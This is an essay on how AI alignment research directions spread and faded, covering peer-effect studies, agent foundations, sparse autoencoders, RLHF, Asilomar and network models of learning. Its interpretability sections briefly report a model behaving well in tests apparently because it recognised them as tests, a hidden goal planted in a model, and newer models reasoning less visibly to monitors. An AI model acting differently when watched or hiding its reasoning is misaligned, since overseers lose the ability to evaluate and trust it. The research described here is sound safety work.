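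In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts but lost colleagues at the same university. He found no sign that even very good colleagues had made them more productive. According to the abstract of an earlier version, professors did benefit from having good co-authors, and the quality of the local faculty was very important for doctoral students, who did not yet have professional contacts elsewhere.

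For mathematics students, Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, estimated the size of this benefit. Raising the quality of the faculty by one standard deviation made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, then compared the dismissals with wartime bombing:

| Loss | Immediate fall in output | Did it last? |
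|---|---|---|
| 10% of human capital (scientists) | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of physical capital (from bombing) | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Dismissing stars did much more damage than dismissing other scientists, because stars attract other successful scientists.

Waldinger measured how much people published and how well they did, but not which topics they chose. Still, his results suggest that newcomers depend on leading scientists much more than established colleagues do. Most of the outsiders in the 2019 death study were already established. A young field with many newcomers could therefore lose more than biomedicine did when a leader dies or leaves, and would have fewer experienced people nearby to fill the gap.

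### Was Planck right?

Planck's remark combines the claim that older scientists resist new theories with the claim that a field changes once they have died. The studies of scientists' deaths mostly concern the second claim.

Azoulay and colleagues note that the first claim has received little support whenever researchers have tested it. In 1978, David Hull and two colleagues examined how British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution. The few who still rejected it ten years after *On the Origin of Species* were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Among those who accepted it, however, age had no bearing on how quickly they did so. A study of geologists' responses to plate tectonics found that older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones.

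The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that scientists generally change their minds when the arguments are good. Most chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within a few years once it explained the main facts, although Joseph Priestley never gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. Plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook material in about twelve years. But both theories turned out to be right and had strong evidence behind them. We can learn little from their acceptance about how people treat a promising approach before the evidence is in, which is the usual situation in a young safety field.

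Older scientists may still do a different kind of work. A May 2026 study in *Science* covered 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. According to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026), as researchers age, they become better at connecting existing ideas but less likely to produce work that replaces those ideas. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, calls this a "nostalgia effect". Fame may add to this effect. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* offers the explanation that famous researchers are pressured to return to whatever first brought them recognition. If so, newcomers who follow a famous researcher may be following someone whose choice of problems has narrowed to meet other people's expectations.

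The 2019 death study only partly supports Planck's second claim. New people and ideas entered a field after a star died, but they usually added to existing work instead of overthrowing it. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The effect was small and uncertain when older stars died, whereas one would expect a larger effect if the main obstacle were older scientists holding on to the ideas of their youth.

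### How far this applies to a young safety field

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other sciences. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and most life scientists work in small, fairly separate subfields. When a star scientist died, many qualified people in nearby subfields could enter the field. They also shared an established understanding of biology and could test each other's results in the laboratory. AI alignment has fewer experienced researchers, and they disagree about what would count as progress.

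They expect insiders to take over more often in sciences that need expensive equipment, and newcomers to have an easier time where people work alone or in very small groups. Alignment includes both kinds of work. Someone with a new mathematical idea in agent foundations needs little more than time and a salary. Someone who wants to study how the most advanced models work internally usually needs a company's permission, whoever the leading researcher is.

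A bigger problem is that the study counted papers, grants and citations, none of which establishes whether the new work was correct. Citations are probably a better guide in biomedicine, where other laboratories can try to use a result, than in alignment, which has no comparable test. If a prominent alignment researcher left and outsiders then wrote many highly cited papers, the field might have made progress on safety or only taken up a new fashion.

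Most stars in the study had been working for decades when they died. The median star earned a doctorate or medical degree in 1957 and died in 1992. Their subfields already had dozens of papers by then. The comparison cannot show what would have happened if a star had died before starting a subfield, because there would have been no papers to count. In alignment, the people accused of narrowing the field are often the ones who founded it. Yudkowsky may have discouraged some approaches in later years, but if he had left in the first few years, there might have been much less of a field for outsiders to enter.

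Azoulay and colleagues suggest that some gatekeeping may be useful when a field is starting, because it can give the field the shared assumptions that Kuhn thought cumulative progress needed. They also suggest that the prospect of leading a new field may encourage people to risk starting one. They did not test either idea, and declined to draw policy conclusions.

Prominent researchers have not kept outsiders away from AI safety as a whole. Most of the recent growth in safety papers at machine learning conferences came from people with no visible connection to the established safety organisations, while nearly all the field's leaders were still active. If prominent researchers do deter outsiders in alignment, the effect is more likely to be limited to particular topics on which one person or group is far ahead.

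### What a similar study of alignment would need

Alignment is too young for many of its leading researchers to have died, so a similar study would have to use departures and closures instead. Their timing would need to be unrelated to how well the research was going. That excludes many closures and changes of course at alignment organisations, because people often drop a direction after disappointing results. Departures because of illness, family or immigration rules would be more suitable.

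A researcher who leaves can also keep giving advice, unlike one who has died. Studying such departures could help separate the effect of a leader's advice from the effect of the jobs the leader had offered.

There would be few cases. In the 2019 study, 452 deaths gave a standard error of 0.029 for the effect on non-collaborators, on the logarithmic scale that Azoulay and colleagues used. If the error grows in the usual way as the number of stars falls, 20 departures would give:

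0.029 × √(452 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.14

An increase would then have to be about 31 per cent to be distinguishable from chance, so an effect of 8.6 per cent, as in biomedicine, would not be detected. Alignment's topics also have fewer papers than most of these subfields, which would make the estimates even less certain. Including departures from other safety fields and from neighbouring parts of machine learning would help, though the cases would be less alike.

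For each departure, the researchers would have to define the topic by its content and include forum posts. They would also need comparison topics of similar size and growth whose leaders stayed. Good matches would be hard to find because a new AI model can make one topic much easier to study without affecting another.

Co-authorship would be a poor way to separate a leader's circle from outsiders in alignment, because the circle also includes people the leader mentored, employed, recommended for grants or regularly advised. If the study counted these people as outsiders, a fall in their output could hide a rise in the output of actual outsiders.

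The most useful outcome to record would again be the topic of each person's first independent project in the field. If newcomers had been deferring to the leader, fewer of them should choose the leader's topic after the departure, while more outsiders should choose it if the leader had been deterring them. Both could happen at once and leave the total almost unchanged, so the researchers should count newcomers, former collaborators and experienced outsiders separately.

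## How research directions in safety were taken up and dropped

When a research direction grows or shrinks, the order of events can help show whether researchers were following a leader, the money or the evidence. Three directions in AI alignment and an episode in biology allow a partial test, because leaders, evidence and money did not always change at the same time.

### Counting events and papers

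A dataset from 2026 covers 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications, new organisations and changes of direction. Its compiler also counted preprints, the papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal:

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability | Learning from human feedback | AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 |
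| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

These counts come from separate keyword searches, so they are better for comparing growth than for working out shares of the field.

The event counts have a more serious flaw, which the compiler acknowledges. They partly reflect how hard the compiler looked, and the search was far more thorough for recent years. For example, foundations and strategy made up six of the nine events recorded in 2005–2013 (67 per cent), and about five of the 82 recorded in 2024–2026, excluding grants and investments (6 per cent). The number of such events hardly changed, while the compiler recorded many more of every other kind.

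The compiler also found that funding and research attention are out of step. For each topic, the calculation was:

gap = papers on the topic ÷ (papers per grant dollar across the field × grant dollars for the topic)

Grants sometimes came after researchers had begun work on a direction and sometimes before. Interpretability scored about 37, because the compiler could trace only about $1 million in grants to it. Governance had more grant money than would be expected from its papers. Specialist organisations had been working on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, since 2022. Evaluations had no traceable grants before 2024 and then received about $97 million, nearly all of it within two years.

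This is weaker evidence against the funding view than it looks. AI companies pay many interpretability researchers' salaries, which do not appear in a list of grants. The calculation also leaves out investment in start-ups, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire.

### Agent foundations

In 2013, MIRI moved its main effort from public outreach to mathematics. Its leaders thought nobody could reliably make a very capable AI safe without a theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Ordinary probability theory, for example, assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it offers no way to assign a probability to an unproved mathematical statement. In 2016, MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time.

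The leaders' endorsement came well before the large grants. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked experts to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support, but still gave $500,000. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy mentioned the researcher's outstanding reputation when it explained the grant. It was therefore relying partly on an eminent scientist's judgement of work it found hard to assess.

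In November 2018, MIRI announced that it was putting much of its effort into research directions begun in 2017 and would keep most new results private by default. In December 2020, it said these directions had largely failed, in that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort. MIRI's separate agent foundations programme continued. In January 2024, MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. The agent foundations researchers left MIRI later that year, and some continued the work elsewhere.

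People changed their minds about how much time they had and what kind of AI to expect, though no experiment had shown that agent foundations could not work. By about 2020, many researchers expected powerful AI to come from large neural networks, which they could run experiments on. The dataset's compiler thinks this made abstract theory less convincing to donors, but presents such explanations as interpretation. Paper counts can't settle the question, because the term "agent foundations" is fairly new, so a keyword search misses most of the early work, and MIRI kept much of its later work private.

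Deference fits the beginning of this history best. Benson-Tilsen followed Yudkowsky into decision theory when MIRI was still small and had not yet received its largest grants. The end fits the funding view somewhat better. Yudkowsky was publicly despairing of alignment by 2022, but MIRI's agent foundations team kept going until MIRI changed its priorities two years later. However, he was pessimistic about nearly every technical approach, so someone who deferred to him had no obvious reason to switch. And since MIRI was both the main champion of agent foundations and its main employer, nobody can observe what would have happened if MIRI had stopped promoting the work but kept the jobs, or the reverse.

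### How sparse autoencoders became popular

Chris Olah's team at Anthropic wanted to explain how language models reach their answers, but ran into a problem. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number in the list seldom stands for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. In a common version, it turns an activation vector x into a longer list f, then uses f to reconstruct x:

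f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the other term penalises having many active entries in f. Researchers call the entries of f latents, and hope each one corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse.

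Two teams, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and one at Anthropic, published the sparse autoencoder method for language models in autumn 2023, and it spread quickly. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga attributes much of this spread to Neel Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. Olah had a less direct influence, through helping to define the problem and through his team's work on one of the two founding papers.

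Sparse autoencoders also had attractions that didn't depend on a charismatic advocate. In May 2024, Anthropic turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then talked about the bridge constantly. That July, Google DeepMind released a large set of trained autoencoders called Gemma Scope, so newcomers no longer had to pay to train their own. Anyone with a new variant could measure whether it reconstructed activations better with the same number of active latents. This gave researchers a steady supply of publishable results, as Wentworth's explanation of crowding on easy problems would predict.

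Nanda has since said that those measurements showed little. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, he recalls that they had "pretty mediocre metrics" and tried to improve the numbers. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. According to agarriga, the reconstructions still explain only about 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

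### What Google DeepMind found

Nanda's team then tested whether autoencoders were useful for a task that mattered outside interpretability. The task was detecting harmful user requests, including those with an added jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Smith and colleagues used 4,046 examples to train this probe on the activations of Gemma 2, a small Google model, and others on the autoencoder's latents. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as one to repeat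 a dangerous question in capital letters.

The team had expected the autoencoder to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data.

| What the probe used | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All the original activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
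| One autoencoder latent | Could not fit even the training examples | Much worse |
| About 20 latents | Good | Distinctly worse |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

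The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, which had helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences, which might otherwise have misled the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough rival method, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

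Sam Marks of Anthropic questioned what the DeepMind test had shown. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few clear concepts won't necessarily generalise better. He also thought that when a simple classifier beats an autoencoder, people should become less optimistic about interpretability in general. Nanda answered that the experiment was only one of his reasons. He said that several other attempts to use autoencoders had failed, that the tool had many known defects, and that good uses should have been easier to find if it were as good as people had hoped.

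Smith and colleagues were more cautious than they appear in many summaries of their work. They stopped prioritizing improvements to autoencoders and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them, but said they would keep using the tool and did not think everyone should abandon it.

### Who left, and when

Researchers moved at different times and gave different reasons:

| When | Who | Reason given |
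|---|---|---|
| Before DeepMind's announcement | Lee Sharkey's group, which had helped to develop the method | Doubts about the theory of how models represent concepts |
| During DeepMind's experiments | A member of the DeepMind team, who moved to other work | Early results |
| March 2025 | The DeepMind team as a whole | Poor results on several tasks, from several groups |
| Afterwards | People who talked to agarriga | Autoencoders "don't work" |

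The people closest to the evidence mostly changed direction first, which is not what happens in a cascade. They didn't need an announcement from Nanda, who helped produce some of the evidence himself.

Researchers further away seem to have waited for DeepMind's announcement before leaving, although several discouraging papers were already out. In one, Heap and colleagues found that the usual method of labelling latents seemed to work about as well on randomly initialised models as on trained ones. Even so, agarriga places the turning point at the announcement, and worries that people have since overcorrected. This timing is consistent with deference, but the announcement also contained new results, so some researchers who left may have read it closely and found its argument convincing.

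The popularity of a research direction can lead people to discount bad news about it. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an outsider guessed that half of mechanistic interpretability was about autoencoders, and thought it unlikely that "so many talented people went astray". That reasoning works only if most of those people had not followed the same few leaders.

The number of preprints on interpretability as a whole rose from 257 in 2024 to 657 in 2025, an increase of 156 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for AI safety overall. In the previous three years, interpretability had grown more slowly than the rest of the field. Some of the 2025 papers report work that began before March, some criticise autoencoders, and the search also covered linear probes, so the totals do not measure how many people stopped using autoencoders. Measuring that would require counting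 new autoencoder projects by the month each began.

Investors also kept funding interpretability. Goodfire raised its $50 million in April 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement. OpenAI later held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. In 2026, researchers on an Anthropic fellowship were still developing new kinds of autoencoder, and in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call the tool valuable.

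### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda's team went further and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task on today's models that tracks a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and checking after about two weeks whether an idea is working. The announcement prompted Hendrycks's remark about "genius worship".

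The team's main example came from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Lindsey's group took the difference between the model's activations on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing real use, and subtracted it as the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent, and autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

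Nanda now thinks autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model and want ideas. They have helped researchers find a goal that someone had deliberately hidden in a model, and signs that a model was planning ahead. But he thinks simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Anthropic's fellows and DeepMind's team can therefore both be right, since a technique may be useful for exploration without justifying a large share of a field's effort.

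People soon took up the new approach, or at least its name. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research agenda. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critic reports seeing more of this worldview lately and argues that the pressure to beat simple methods will crowd out work aimed at understanding. If newcomers adopt the approach because Nanda recommends it, he will have kept his influence despite changing his mind.

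Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems, and evidence that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Members of the team have also been working on other tools, including an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

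Anthropic changed direction a year after DeepMind, but it wasn't necessarily following DeepMind's lead. DeepMind's team had taken its leading example from Lindsey's team at Anthropic, and both teams were working with models that had become much more interesting to study. This is another case of Manski's reflection problem. Anthropic also had a practical reason to want quick results, since it had to explain its own models' behaviour to the public.

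Deference and ease of work could explain the boom in autoencoders about equally well. The retreat from them, at least among specialists, looks more like a response to evidence. Critics of deference can point out that researchers took well over a year to run a basic comparison with a linear probe. Defenders of deference can reply that a prominent team ran the comparison on its own favourite tool, published the bad result and was widely believed. A result from an unknown group might have taken longer to change as many minds.

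### Learning from human feedback

RLHF had both prominent advocates and commercial value. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential early demonstration of the method. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward for training. With about 900 judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which its designers would have struggled to define in code.

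Four years after the advocates endorsed RLHF, researchers were still posting only 25 preprints a year on it. The number rose to 43 in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF, that November. In 2023 the number of RLHF preprints grew more than sixfold, to 275, while AI safety preprints as a whole only doubled. Most of the researchers who took up RLHF therefore did so after it had helped to make a successful product, not when well-known alignment researchers first recommended it.

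The dataset contains no grants for the topic, so grants cannot explain its growth. The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in March 2017, shortly before the backflip paper came out, was general support. After that, companies had their own reasons to pay for the work.

RLHF is also close to being a topic that lost its champions but kept its funding. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and turned to theory. Leike, who had led alignment work there, left in May 2024. Neither departure visibly slowed the growth in RLHF papers, which reached 1,777 in 2025, as one would expect if newcomers were following jobs and useful results. The test is imperfect because neither man told people to stop working on RLHF, and by then most of the people using it probably did not think of themselves as alignment researchers.

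Part of the growth also came from methods that needed less computing. In 2023, researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The dataset's search included this method and similar ones, so the counts from 2023 onwards cover more than the original technique.

Funding and usefulness explain the spread of RLHF much better than deference does. Its usefulness was also evidence in the method's favor, because it made models follow instructions better. But as Ngo complains, most of the researchers involved never moved on to the harder problem of supervising more capable systems. The field may have converged on RLHF too early because it worked well at something slightly different from its original purpose.

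### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that this recombinant DNA might turn harmless laboratory bacteria into dangerous ones. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They could not enforce the request, but researchers generally complied.

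About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into detailed rules for the scientists it funded.

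The organisers had set the meeting's scope in advance, and one of them, David Baltimore, said at the start that it would not cover biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Yet some participants thought weapons were the greater danger. Before the conference, a working group on plasmids (the small rings of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria) had written that military applications were perhaps the greatest hazard of all, and had urged governments to ban them by treaty. The conference's final statement did not include this proposal.

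Historians broadly confirm that the agenda was narrow, but they do not treat this as an oversight. Susan Wright argues that defining the problem as containment made it a technical matter that biologists could solve themselves, which helped them keep control of policy. J. Benjamin Hurlbut makes the related argument that experts claimed the right to decide which risks deserved public attention. At the time, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private, and a group of radical scientists objected in an open letter to the conference that the people who wanted to do the research should not regulate it.

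Berg later defended the agenda, saying that the organisers had little time and that applications such as altering human genes were still speculative, whereas scientists had to decide at once whether to continue their experiments. This defence is reasonable on ethics but weaker on weapons, because the plasmid group had raised weapons before the meeting began.

How the organisers framed the danger affected what people worked on. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent much of the following year building a strain of bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, and the NIH approved it in 1976. Other scientists tested whether recombinant bacteria could cause disease. The results were reassuring, no serious accident occurred, and the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s. The field therefore got fairly quick and useful feedback on the question the organisers had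 chosen.

But the organisers' eminence did not guarantee that other scientists would follow them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, opposed the restrictions at Asilomar, as did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate. Accounts of the meeting often partly credit the final agreement to a session in which lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if anyone was hurt. The scientists therefore also had a self-interested reason to agree with the organisers, and once the NIH had issued its rules, those who wanted its grants had to follow them whatever they believed.

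The AI case that Asilomar most resembles is the neglect of persuasion that Benson-Tilsen complains about. In both, a few respected people helped decide what kind of problem others thought they were facing. The record is clearer for Asilomar because the organisers announced what they were leaving out. The danger they left out was real, since the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. But a broader agenda might not have made any difference, since even the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after the conference, did not stop the programme.

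## When a variety of approaches beats early agreement, and how a field can keep it

In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach. Researchers had been reporting such bacteria since the 1880s, and some suspected the bacteria caused ulcers. After Palmer's study, nearly everyone dropped the idea and studied stomach acid instead. But Palmer had used a stain that hardly shows these bacteria. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, by all accounts successfully, but no journal would publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

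Palmer's study was large and careful, so each researcher who switched to studying stomach acid made a sensible choice. Together, though, these choices harmed medical research, because only people looking for the bacteria could produce evidence about them. Medicine would have done better with transient diversity, in which researchers pursue several approaches long enough to learn which is best, and then agree. Unlike people in a cascade, who copy choices without seeing the evidence behind them, the ulcer researchers saw the evidence and still made a collective mistake.

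### Four researchers and a new treatment

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studies this kind of mistake with a model that he took from two economists. Simulated researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, they use the method they think better, see their own results and those of the people they have links to, and update their beliefs. The odds that the new method is better change like this:

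new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each result a researcher sees has an L, which is the probability of that result if the new method is better, divided by its probability if the new method is worse. Results from the old method have an L of 1 because they are equally likely in both cases.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers. Two of them, C and D, think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it. It is better, but both get an unlucky result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result therefore has an L of 2/3, so anyone who sees both multiplies their odds that the treatment is better by 4/9.

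| Researcher | Belief in the new treatment at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | – |
| B | 49% | 30% | – |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If they share their results, all four will prefer the old treatment. They will never discover their mistake, because using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one. If D had not heard about C's result, she would have tried the new treatment again.

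The chance of two unlucky results in the first round is 0.4², or 16 per cent. Zollman stops there, but we can apply the same rules to later rounds. When each result is unlucky 40 per cent of the time, the chance that unlucky results will ever outnumber lucky ones by m is (0.4/0.6)ᵐ. D is the last to give up, and does so when unlucky results are two ahead, so a group that shares everything abandons the better treatment (2/3)², or about 44 per cent, of the time.

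Now suppose that C and D work separately and compare results only after many rounds. C gives up as soon as she has one more unlucky result than lucky ones, which has a probability of 2/3. D gives up when she has two more, which has a probability of 4/9. The group loses the better treatment only if both give up, which has a probability of 2/3 × 4/9, or about 30 per cent. Otherwise, whoever kept going will have more than enough evidence to convince the others.

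### Fewer links, fewer mistakes

Zollman simulated larger groups with three patterns of links. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one member whose results everybody sees, and in a complete network everybody sees everybody's results. The new method was always better. Researchers in rings discovered this most often, followed by those in wheels and then those in complete networks, but complete networks were by far the fastest.

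He then tried every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks with more of the possible links were less reliable. Networks of six succeeded about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, but their average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to over a thousand, so a small gain in reliability could take much longer. When the new method gave disappointing results, four times as many people switched in a complete network as in the most reliable one.

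In Zollman's simulations, a very well-connected researcher did harm only by adding links to the network. How evenly the links were spread didn't affect success, and giving everyone as many links as the best-connected member made things worse. This doesn't show that prominent researchers are harmless in real fields, because the researchers in the model share only results and never defer to each other about what to work on.

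The economists Bala and Goyal (1993), who devised the model, had already shown in *Learning from Neighbors* how much damage a few widely observed people can do. They imagine an endless line of people who each see the results of the person on either side. If these people start with reasonably optimistic beliefs, they are certain to settle on the better method eventually. The economists then add a "royal family" of five people whose results everyone sees.

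Suppose that the new method works 60 per cent of the time, the old one works half the time, and everyone starts out between 50 and 69 per cent confident that the new one is better. The chance that all five royals fail in the first round is 0.4⁵, or 1 per cent. If they do, everyone else sees five failures and at most three successes, their own and their two neighbours'. Each success multiplies a person's odds that the new method is better by 3/2, and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. Even the luckiest person's odds therefore fall to 4/9 of what they were, which is enough to change the mind of the most confident person in the line. Everyone abandons the new method for good, although it has just worked for 60 per cent of them.

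Bala and Goyal also show that a wide enough spread of beliefs removes this danger. If a few people are very confident in the new method, the royals' bad luck will not stop them, and their results can persuade everyone else later. The four medical researchers show how much one enthusiast helps. Suppose that they share everything, as before, and that only D's starting belief changes:

| D's starting belief | Chance that the group abandons a better treatment | Average number of experiments before it abandons a worse one |
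|---|---|---|
| 66% | 44% | 10 |
| 80% | 20% | 20 |
| 95% | 4% | 40 |

Stubborn researchers run extra experiments when they are wrong, but nobody has to hide any results. If they also see few of each other's results, they may never agree. Stubbornness also maintains variety only when researchers favour different approaches. If they all got their confidence from the same leader, they will all persist with the same approach and none with its rivals.

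### When fewer links stop helping

Zollman's simulations used an extremely hard problem, in which the better method worked 50.1 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated them with easier problems, larger groups and different amounts of data. With six researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell to about 2 percentage points when the better method worked 51 per cent of the time, and to effectively zero when it worked 53 per cent of the time.

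Misleading results become rarer as the new method's advantage over the old one grows. If the new method works 50.1 per cent of the time, it has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding in fewer than half of 1,000 trials and so looking worse than the old one. If it works 51 per cent of the time, that chance is 25 per cent, and at 53 per cent it is 3 per cent. When misleading results are rare, there is little to gain by keeping them from spreading.

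Larger groups also gained less from having fewer links, even on Zollman's original problem. Groups of 100 researchers found the better method 99.1 per cent of the time in complete networks and 100 per cent of the time in rings. But they took an average of 20 rounds in complete networks and 1,977 in rings.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that nobody should advise real scientists to communicate less. The advice would help only with hard problems, and researchers can't tell in advance how hard a problem is, because that depends on the difference between the two methods, which they are still trying to measure. There are also better ways to get the same benefit, such as gathering more data or having some people test the method they think is worse. In related simulations where researchers often tested the method they thought was worse, complete networks, in which everyone shares results with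 everyone else, did better than rings, in which each researcher shares only with two neighbors. Rosenstock and colleagues do endorse transient diversity, which improves results across many versions of the model.

Results from a model built on arguments instead of success rates also favour communication. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, simulate researchers who explore rival theories, find objections and look for replies to them. When a researcher finds a problem with her theory, she first tries to solve it, as real scientists usually do. More sharing helped or at least did no harm. Groups whose members all worked on the same theory did worse if they concealed objections to it. However, Borg and colleagues counted a run as a success if no theory had more researchers than the best one, which is easier to achieve than getting everyone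 to agree on the best theory.

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of people working on a complicated problem with many fairly good solutions. Well-connected groups improved faster, but poorly connected groups found better solutions in the end. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this in 2012 with 256 online experiments, each with a group of 16 people. The well-connected groups did better, even though the type of problem should have favoured the poorly connected ones. Mason and Watts attribute this to how people decided when to copy others' solutions and when to look for new ones.

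Two other experiments support the worry about too many links. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, had people guess a hidden fact one after another, using a private clue and some of the earlier guesses. Seeing other people's guesses improved accuracy twice as much when each person saw few of them as when each saw many. Dasaratha and He think this happened because people didn't notice that the guesses they saw had influenced each other. In *Learning in Networks*, people in three kinds of large network guessed repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' guesses. A network with a royal family was more likely than the others to stay agreed on a wrong answer.

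The experiments' results may differ because of what participants could see. Mason and Watts's participants learned how well each solution had scored, so copying a neighbour meant copying something that had worked. In the other two experiments, participants saw only other people's opinions. If so, a field should share its results as widely as possible but be more careful about sharing opinions on what to work on. Newcomers to AI alignment mostly ask senior researchers for such opinions.

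### Fitting in, and copying whatever looks successful

Zollman's researchers care only about which method works. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, add a wish to do what one's neighbours do. A researcher with a neighbours using method A and b neighbours using method B gives method A this value:

k(a − b) + expected success rate of A

The value of B is calculated in the same way, and k measures how much people want to conform. Groups of ten chose between a method that worked 55 per cent of the time and one that worked 50 per cent of the time. They ended up using the better method 96 per cent of the time when k was almost zero, but only 55 per cent of the time when k was 0.1. At that level, having one more neighbour on the worse method than on the better one counts for 0.2 in the comparison, four times the 0.05 difference in their success rates.

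Conformity was even more harmful when there were more methods to choose from. When k was 0.5, groups found the best of five methods 19 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have by picking at random. Groups that did not care about conforming found it more than 88 per cent of the time.

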